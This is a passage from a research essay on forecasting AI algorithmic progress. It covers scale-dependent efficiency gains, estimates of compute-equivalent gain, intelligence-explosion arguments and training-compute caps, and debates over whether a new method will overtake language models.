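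4. Report the crossing point as a range. Refit the curves to many random samples of the runs, once with a shared floor and once with separate floors, and give the share of fits in which the curves cross at all. The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between two exponents, so the range will often span several powers of ten.

5. State the budgets, data and measure for which the claim holds, and how far beyond the fitted runs anyone has checked it. *ArchSpace* checked its predictions at up to ten times its largest fitted budget, and Lourie and colleagues checked theirs at about 64 times. A study of this kind could support the claim that one method leads from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP with a shrinking advantage, and that the curves may cross somewhere above 10²² FLOP. It could not support the claim that either method will lead at every larger budget.

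## Forecasting algorithmic progress when gains depend on scale

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply the growth in training compute by the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If training compute grows fourfold a year and each year's methods need a third as much compute as the previous year's, "effective compute" grows twelvefold a year. This calculation works if a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the old and new methods' curves have different slopes, part of the measured saving comes from the growth in compute and would stop if compute stopped growing.

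### When the two rates can be multiplied

Suppose two methods have the same floor. Above it, the old method's loss is a₁·C^(−b₁) and the new one's is a₂·C^(−b₂). The new method's compute-equivalent gain at a budget of C is then

(a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) · C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every C, as the forecasts assume. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers, 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.39. Increasing compute 10,000-fold then makes the gain about 36 times larger, even with no new algorithms.

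*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show how increasing compute alone can look like steady research progress. In it, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, a comparison with LSTMs would show algorithms improving by 39% a year, even though they had not changed since 2018.

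The measured rate therefore depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, because they treat mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain.

The usual formula for capability is A·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while A is less than T. If compute is fixed, capability in this version cannot exceed T², however good the research.

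### The eight-month estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the rate of progress. It fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets, with each model's parameters and data counting for more the later it was published. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold.

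Ho and colleagues also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the main one, so the data gave little basis for choosing between parallel curves and curves with different slopes. Recent models also tended to be large, which made it hard to separate the effect of newer methods from that of more compute. The researchers warned that they had not directly observed a gain anywhere near 22,000, and that recent innovations might do little for very small models.

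### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from individual innovations. In the latest version of their paper, they extrapolate the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they estimate was a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
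|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. An earlier version of the paper put their share at 91%, at a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 22,000 from Ho's study is 6.5 times the new total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the gap. The 352 also depends on extending the LSTM's curve far beyond the largest LSTM they trained.

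The Chinchilla rebalancing changed how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, recommended dividing it about evenly between the two. With 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 40 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

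Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting gain by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is exactly right. It gives the following values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

The two curves touch near 10¹⁹ FLOP but never cross, because the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla split is best at every budget. An experimenter working between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen almost no difference between the two rules. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers this as one reason the mistake lasted until 2022. Another is that finding it took many expensive training runs.

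These gains assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows how it chose the split between model size and training data.

### Progress with compute held fixed

Forethought used the earlier version's figures to estimate how much of the progress would have happened without growth in compute. Along the path that compute actually took from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

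The 7-month figure is close to Ho's 8 months only if the gains are counted from 2017. The baseline is an LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, which is also when Ho's data start. Spread over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025, the same gains give a doubling time of about 11 months, or about 21 months at fixed compute. With either start date, progress at fixed compute is about half as fast.

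The revised paper supports a somewhat smaller slowdown. Its total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, or a doubling every 11 months. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, its fitted curves imply a gain of roughly 85 to 180 times over the same period, depending on how one combines the rounded figures. That would be a doubling every 18 to 21 months.

Even the slower rate may overstate future progress, because nearly all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from a single change, the switch to transformers. Forethought points out that the doubling time would be far longer without it. Smaller budgets saw less progress even with that switch included. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would provide.

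If the gain from mixtures of experts grows with compute, as it did in the experiments described earlier, then an even larger share of past progress depended on scale.

### Improvements that work on small models

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports a direct test of individual improvements. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added them to a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that the team considered independent of scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times: layer normalization, rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention). By comparison, Josephson puts the gain from the transformer itself at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

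The test covered only one model size, so it can't show whether the gain would stay the same in larger models. The classification relied partly on the literature, for example on whether an improvement appeared in both small and large models. FlashAttention saves time on the chip but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found an even smaller combined gain from four refinements made to transformers after 2017. When they removed each refinement separately from a modern transformer and multiplied the effects, they got a factor of 3.55. Removing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33 according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 in a comparison of individual runs. They compare removing a single refinement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Forecasts that multiply separately measured gains will therefore tend to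 be too high.

Neither experiment measured improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of yearly public text collections and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data increased efficiency 12-fold and the newest recipe 3.7-fold, judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests. Together, they increased efficiency only about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold increase that multiplying the two gains would give.

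Their result differs from Gundlach's partly because their oldest recipe was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach's breakdown. Patel and Han also suspect that the gains from data are smaller for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. The filtering experiments described earlier support this. A forecast based on small models could therefore underestimate the gains from architecture at large scales and overestimate the gains from data.

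### Loss is not the capability people want

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining loss rather than performance on the tasks people use AI systems for. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning have greatly improved task performance, but the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues leaves them out. Forethought calls the scale dependence of these methods deeply uncertain. It expects reinforcement learning to work better on larger models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured the gains from these methods at each level of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for loss.

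Progress looks much faster when measured by capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 using a general capability score. The least compute used to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), collected such estimates and gave a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The interval is wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and an estimated rate may depend on only a few models.

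Ho, who was also the first author of the eight-month study, accepts that scale dependence explains part of its result. But he doubts that it explains recent progress, since capabilities improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation. Some of the improvement comes from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This lowers the compute recorded for the small model, which doesn't include the compute that went into the larger one.

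The problem of different slopes remains when progress is measured with capability scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. The paper notes that if progress also makes the line steeper, it could improve capability much more at large compute budgets than at small ones. Testing this would require models built with the same methods at very different scales, and leading developers rarely publish such models.

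### AI researchers with fixed compute

The size of these effects matters for the debate over a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. In the usual model, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, where r is the return on research. Efficiency therefore doubles each time cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI systems do the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles how much research they can do in a given time, the pace of progress depends on r. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, because the factor is then less than two, and progress slows if r is below 1.

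Forecasters estimate r from past progress, and most have credited research with gains that partly came from growing compute. If a past estimate of r was 1.5 and half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from more compute, then r for research alone would be 0.75, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. Ho also describes a correction that would raise r. Many estimates assume that efficiency triples each year, and his guess of a tenfold yearly increase would roughly double them. The two corrections could nearly cancel, although they come from different measures of progress. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out.

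Forethought argues that scale dependence could lower or raise one's estimate of progress at fixed compute. One reason to lower it is that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, and the future will probably resemble the past. But scale dependence also makes the past a worse guide, which could justify a higher estimate. If each level of compute makes different algorithms useful, researchers with 10³² FLOP might find many that were useless at 10²⁷. Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a discussion of the first version of Gundlach's paper, split in the same way. One took the 91% figure as strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody can predict what a third would do.

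The first argument is stronger if compute stops growing soon. The second mostly widens the range of possible outcomes, and it applies best if compute grows a great deal before AI systems take over the research. It is also not evidence that the undiscovered algorithms will be easy to find.

Small trials could mislead AI researchers about some kinds of improvement but not others. A small trial would have picked the transformer over the LSTM, but it could easily have missed the benefit of the Chinchilla rebalancing. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms may be worse at small scales and better at large ones, in which case a limit on compute would prevent people from discovering them as well as using them.

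Tom Davidson, whose 2023 paper defined compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are now close to the largest size. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. If so, AI researchers at a large company could make considerable progress with their existing chips, while those with only a few chips would miss more of these effects.

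Growth in compute also lets researchers run more experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. It assumes that discovering new algorithms depends on experiments, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow discovery, even if every algorithm reduced compute needs by the same factor at every scale. Because this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the forecast isn't evidence against one.

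Past progress may also understate what researchers could do with fixed compute, because they had little reason to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers who knew their compute was fixed might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

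### Caps on training compute

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs to prevent dangerous AI systems. Better algorithms weaken such a cap, since a run of the permitted size produces a more capable model every year. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and partly for that reason it would also restrict research on algorithms.

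The table shows how long it would be before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match the largest runs so far if each rate continued under the cap. Mohri and colleagues estimate that those largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the capped run catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 14 |
| Forethought, compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 times | 10 |
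| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 1.5 to 2 |

If past gains in loss are the right guide, scale dependence adds about four years to the life of the cap and weakens the case for restricting research. The cap would fail within a few years if the capability measures are right instead. The highest rates probably exaggerate this danger, because they describe developers catching up with stronger existing models that they can learn from. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still learn from today's strongest models, but no one would be training stronger ones.

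A cap might also leave part of the gain from scale-dependent methods unused. Researchers could discover a method that gives a threefold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP and would give a much larger one at 10²⁷. Anyone who then broke the cap, or trained a large model after it ended, would get the additional gain at once. So even if a cap slows progress while it lasts, later progress could be faster than the earlier trend would suggest.

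Forethought also considers the opposite policy, letting compute grow while slowing research on algorithms. A scenario called *AI 2040* proposes this policy, with the largest runs growing from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts it would work, because more compute makes scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might match an LSTM with a hundredth of the compute, and someone would soon see the difference. Restrictions on research would therefore be less effective without a cap on compute, and a cap would also make them less necessary.

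## Forecasting whether a new method will overtake the leading one

Nobody can extend the performance curve of a method that doesn't exist yet or is only a weak prototype, so forecasts of whether it will overtake the leading method rely on general views about how innovations arrive. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold opposing views on this, and in September 2021 they tried to find predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, an institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. They mainly discussed how suddenly AI would become powerful, which depends partly on how big an advantage a new method has when it first beats the old one.

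### Saturating techniques and shrinking innovations

Yudkowsky thinks more compute helps a technique only up to a point, after which researchers need a new technique before further compute is useful. He didn't expect stacking more layers onto existing networks to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought it would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps as many as four. He would be less surprised if an old method couldn't match a new one with ten times the compute than if the new method matched the old one's results with a tenth of the compute.

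Christiano expected the advantage from any single innovation to shrink as a field grows. He defined an innovation as a discovery that took little work compared with all the earlier work on the problem. One good team can make a huge improvement on a problem that few people have worked on, but in a crowded field others have usually found the easy improvements already. He said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and that within a few years he would be very surprised. For tasks that could transform the economy, he expected the largest single gains to be less than twofold.

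Christiano applied the same reasoning to Go in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky earlier that month. He attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to how little anyone had invested in Go programs before. He later added that nobody had tracked neural Go programs because they had been worse than traditional ones until about two years earlier. On this view, a new method improves unnoticed while it is behind and passes the old one when both are already good.

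Christiano accepted the transformer as evidence against his view because he read the original paper as showing a gain of about 100 times for English to German translation and 10 times for English to French. Those figures later proved to be poorly supported. Most innovations since then, including Muon and refinements to the transformer, have stayed under his threshold. Mixtures of experts exceeded it at larger scales, but many groups spent years developing them, so they may not count as a single innovation by his definition. His prediction is hard to test because people can disagree about how much work an improvement took.

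### Whether recurrent networks would have stalled

Gwern Branwen objected that the transformer was the kind of break that Christiano considered unlikely. Recurrent networks seemed to improve little beyond about 100 million parameters. Without transformers, Gwern argued, OpenAI would have spent perhaps $10 million on a giant recurrent network, found that it barely helped, and given up on scaling. Researchers would have kept using small models. The later the transformer was invented, the more unused compute would have been available for it.

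Gwern thought people could already see what would have happened without the transformer, since no better recurrent network had appeared. Christiano replied that nobody can observe this, because it depends on what researchers would have tried instead. By 2017 they were already combining LSTMs with attention, and he described the transformer as roughly that combination without the LSTM. For the field to stall as Gwern imagined, researchers would have had to overlook attention as well. Christiano also thought anything designed for one scale works badly far beyond it unless people keep adjusting it.

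Later experiments support each of them on a different point. The classic LSTM does fall further behind as compute grows, as Gwern said. But the xLSTM and Apple's modified LSTM both worked well at 7 billion parameters, so redesigned recurrent networks could make good use of far more compute than the classic LSTM could. Both redesigns came after the transformer, and Apple's borrowed parts from modern networks, so they don't show that anyone would have made them if the transformer hadn't been invented.

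### Slopes and the size of the jump

Performance jumps only if the largest budgets are already well past the crossing point when someone first builds the new method at full size. Christiano expects the two curves to have similar slopes and people to discover the new method early, so its lead would be small at first. Yudkowsky expects the old curve to flatten while the new one stays steep, and he thinks a field can miss a good idea for years.

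Different slopes alone don't produce a large jump. If two methods share a floor and have exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, as in the fits for LSTMs and transformers, the new method's compute-equivalent gain reaches four only at about 35 times the compute of the crossing point. Budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would take about two and a half years to reach that level, or about five and a half years with the speech study's exponents of 0.167 and 0.197. A new method built at full size soon after the crossing would therefore stay within Christiano's limit even if its curve were much steeper. With the first pair of exponents, a method discovered ten years after the crossing would start with a gain of about 240.

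The disagreement is largely about how long a better method can go unnoticed. In his reply to Gwern, Christiano agreed that takeoff would be sudden if people were using methods that stopped improving at, say, 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers already had 10³⁰ available and a new method brought a more than tenfold gain. But he didn't think the transformer was a good example of this. He expected less room for such jumps as spending neared its limits, because a new method could no longer get a training run ten times larger than the old one's. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of around 30%.

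### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for events that would fit one of their views better than the other. Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought such a proof would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly sped up economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output.

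The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came first, when the world economy was growing at far less than 7% a year. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026, and that he had found it with the company's language model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

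The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AGI was fairly far off and 40% if it was within five years. Christiano's estimate was one in three, so a proof would shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1.2 to 2. This comparison is rough because they were not estimating exactly the same thing. The proof also may not count as automated, since Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that it took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. A day after giving his estimate, Christiano said that a proof would not be very surprising and that jumps in performance would be better evidence.

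The proof is even weaker evidence about whether a new method will overtake language models, because a language model produced it. When Yudkowsky suggested the test, he suspected that existing techniques might be able to prove the hypothesis while still lacking important ideas needed for AGI.

### Rival technologies in other industries

Christiano's side relied on the history of technology. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the debate, argued that large jumps from a single idea have been rare among thousands of past innovations, including those in computer science, so a forecast that depends on one should get a lower probability. Yudkowsky replied that such histories don't predict particular inventions. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose plane flew after earlier machines had failed, and said nobody could have predicted the date from trends in travel. Ajeya Cotra, who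 forecasts AI progress and took Christiano's side, answered that the first flight didn't immediately change the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce.

In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that the performance curves of two rivals could cross more than once or never. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), they extended this to 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and painkillers. They followed the technologies for about 50 years on average and measured each by its best product's performance on what mattered most to ordinary buyers, such as storage capacity.

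Of the 36 technologies, 17 performed worse than the leader when they entered the market, and six of those later overtook it. The true success rate for challengers is probably higher, because the 17 include the incandescent bulb, which was the first electric lamp in the data and so had no electric rival to overtake. They also include LED lamps, which entered in 1971 and were still behind when the lighting data ended in 2000, but have since become more efficient than the older kinds. A new technology was most likely to take the lead in its early years, but it can also do so after decades, as LED lamps did.

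Sood and Tellis found four cases in which a technology that had lost the lead regained it, two in computer memory and two in lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved greatly and moved ahead again. Progress in most technologies was similarly uneven, with long pauses between large improvements. A later paper by Sood, Tellis and colleagues, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, proposes a model of this pattern called Step And Wait. The paper studied 25 technologies and found that steady growth rules such as Moore's law did not hold for all of them, even within a single market.

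Market share was more stable than performance. The 2010 study found no case in which buyers switched to a new technology and later switched back. Incandescent bulbs kept most of the market for decades after other lamps surpassed them. A forecast of which AI method people will use could therefore be right even if a forecast of which performs best is wrong.

These histories plot performance against calendar years, so they can't show whether the curves of two fixed methods would cross again as compute grows. A calendar plot combines the effects of a method's efficiency, the money people spend on it, and the improvements they make to it. For example, suppose two AI methods perform equally well at any given level of compute, but one gets only 1% as much compute as the other. If both budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the method with less compute will appear to be about 3.3 years behind. If investors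 shifted their funding to it, it could overtake the other in a single year without either method improving. The histories of lamps and printers are most useful for predicting contests between two methods that people are still improving.

### Neural networks and support vector machines

Neural networks have lost and regained the lead. In the 1990s many researchers turned from them to *support vector machines* (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. SVMs had fewer settings to tune, and training always found the best solution for those settings, whereas training a neural network could get stuck in a poor one.

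Neural networks and SVMs were close competitors on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.7% for their best neural networks and 0.8% for the best SVM. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reduced the SVM's error to 0.56%. A year later Patrice Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a neural network. Each lead was 10 to 16 images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so chance could explain some of the reversals.

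The neural networks' later win was much clearer. The ImageNet contest gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs and counted an answer as wrong if none of a system's five guesses was the right label. The 2011 winner used SVMs on hand-designed image features and had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the next-best team's was 26.2%.

More data and compute favoured the neural network. A standard SVM compares training examples in pairs, and ImageNet has about 720 billion pairs, compared with 1.8 billion for MNIST. The 2011 winner avoided these pairwise comparisons by using a simpler linear SVM, but that version depended more on its hand-designed features. AlexNet also used better training techniques and graphics chips that had not existed in the 1990s. Like Stockfish in 2020, the neural network had changed between losing the lead and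 regaining it.

### Candidates to succeed language models

The same questions now apply to language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the need for a new method wouldn't put AGI far in the future. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

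T/(T + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so this gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years. He expects faster progress than these estimates imply because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI itself will help.

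The answer depends heavily on which past advance one picks. Alexander's list also includes the use of extra compute for reasoning, which he dates to 2024. If AGI needs only an advance of that size, the same rule gives an even chance that one will arrive within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether the next important advance will supply what language models lack.

He also argues that a new method would probably start where language models stall and then improve at about the same rate. Companies have little reason to risk a change while scaling still works. If it stops working, they can try the alternatives they know about and give the best one enormous amounts of compute. Christiano likewise expects the curves to cross with a small gap. But having compute available could also cause a jump, because a method with a steeper curve would get a full-sized run immediately. On ImageNet,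 the change was abrupt. The winning error fell by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, then by 10.5 points when a neural network took over.

LeCun expects a different method to overtake language models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes his alternative. His design predicts a compressed description of what will happen, leaving out unimportant detail, rather than predicting each word or pixel. An agent could use such a *world model* to simulate actions before choosing one. A robot running V-JEPA 2, an early version from Meta, moved objects it had not seen before. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is pursuing systems that learn entirely from their own experience. LeCun and Silver have each started a company that raised about a billion dollars or more.

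The best argument for both is that people learn from much less experience than machines do. The article's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. But the 50 hours don't include her earlier years of learning how objects and people move, or whatever evolution had built into her brain. A learning curve for TabPFN similarly leaves out its training on artificial tables. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may be better only at learning the things that matter in the human world. A method could also need less data than a language model but more compute for the same result, and it would then lead only where data were scarce.

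World models are still a long way from replacing language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds them, told the newsletter Transformer that they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which puts them years behind. They need video of ordinary activities, which is harder to collect than text. It is also unclear how much of a world model language models already have. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board. Another predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map contained impossible streets.

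Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects a much larger jump. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. People with essentially the same brains went from gathering food to building rockets, so he thinks this algorithm can achieve a great deal once it works. He also thinks it would need far less compute than language models and might look unimpressive until shortly before it became extremely capable. If so, forecasters would get almost no warning of the crossing from the new method's early curve.

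The existence of brains, which Byrnes cites, is a good reason to think a more efficient method is possible. It is weaker evidence about when someone will find that method, or whether early versions would look unimpressive. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that language models can do mathematics that many people expected to require a new method. This makes it more likely that language models will reach AGI before anyone finds Byrnes's algorithm, though it doesn't refute his argument.

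Other researchers expect language models to absorb their rivals' best ideas. Language models have already adopted reinforcement learning, and some now combine attention with recurrence. Google DeepMind and Meta are building world models too. In Sood and Tellis's data, new technologies from firms already in a market were more likely to take the lead than those from newcomers. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is less sure that existing techniques will be enough, and sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

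Silver would reply that reinforcement learning only refines what a language model has already learned from people, whereas he wants it to produce the intelligence itself. The pass@k experiments partly support him, although some models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that their base models could not.

As in Sutton's argument with Patel, people could disagree about whether it counts as a crossing when the leading method absorbs the new one. If a system learned a tenth of what it knew from text and the rest from its own experience, some people would call it an improved language model and others would say language models had been overtaken. A useful forecast would settle this in advance, for example by predicting whether the best system in 2030 will have used most of its training compute to predict human text.
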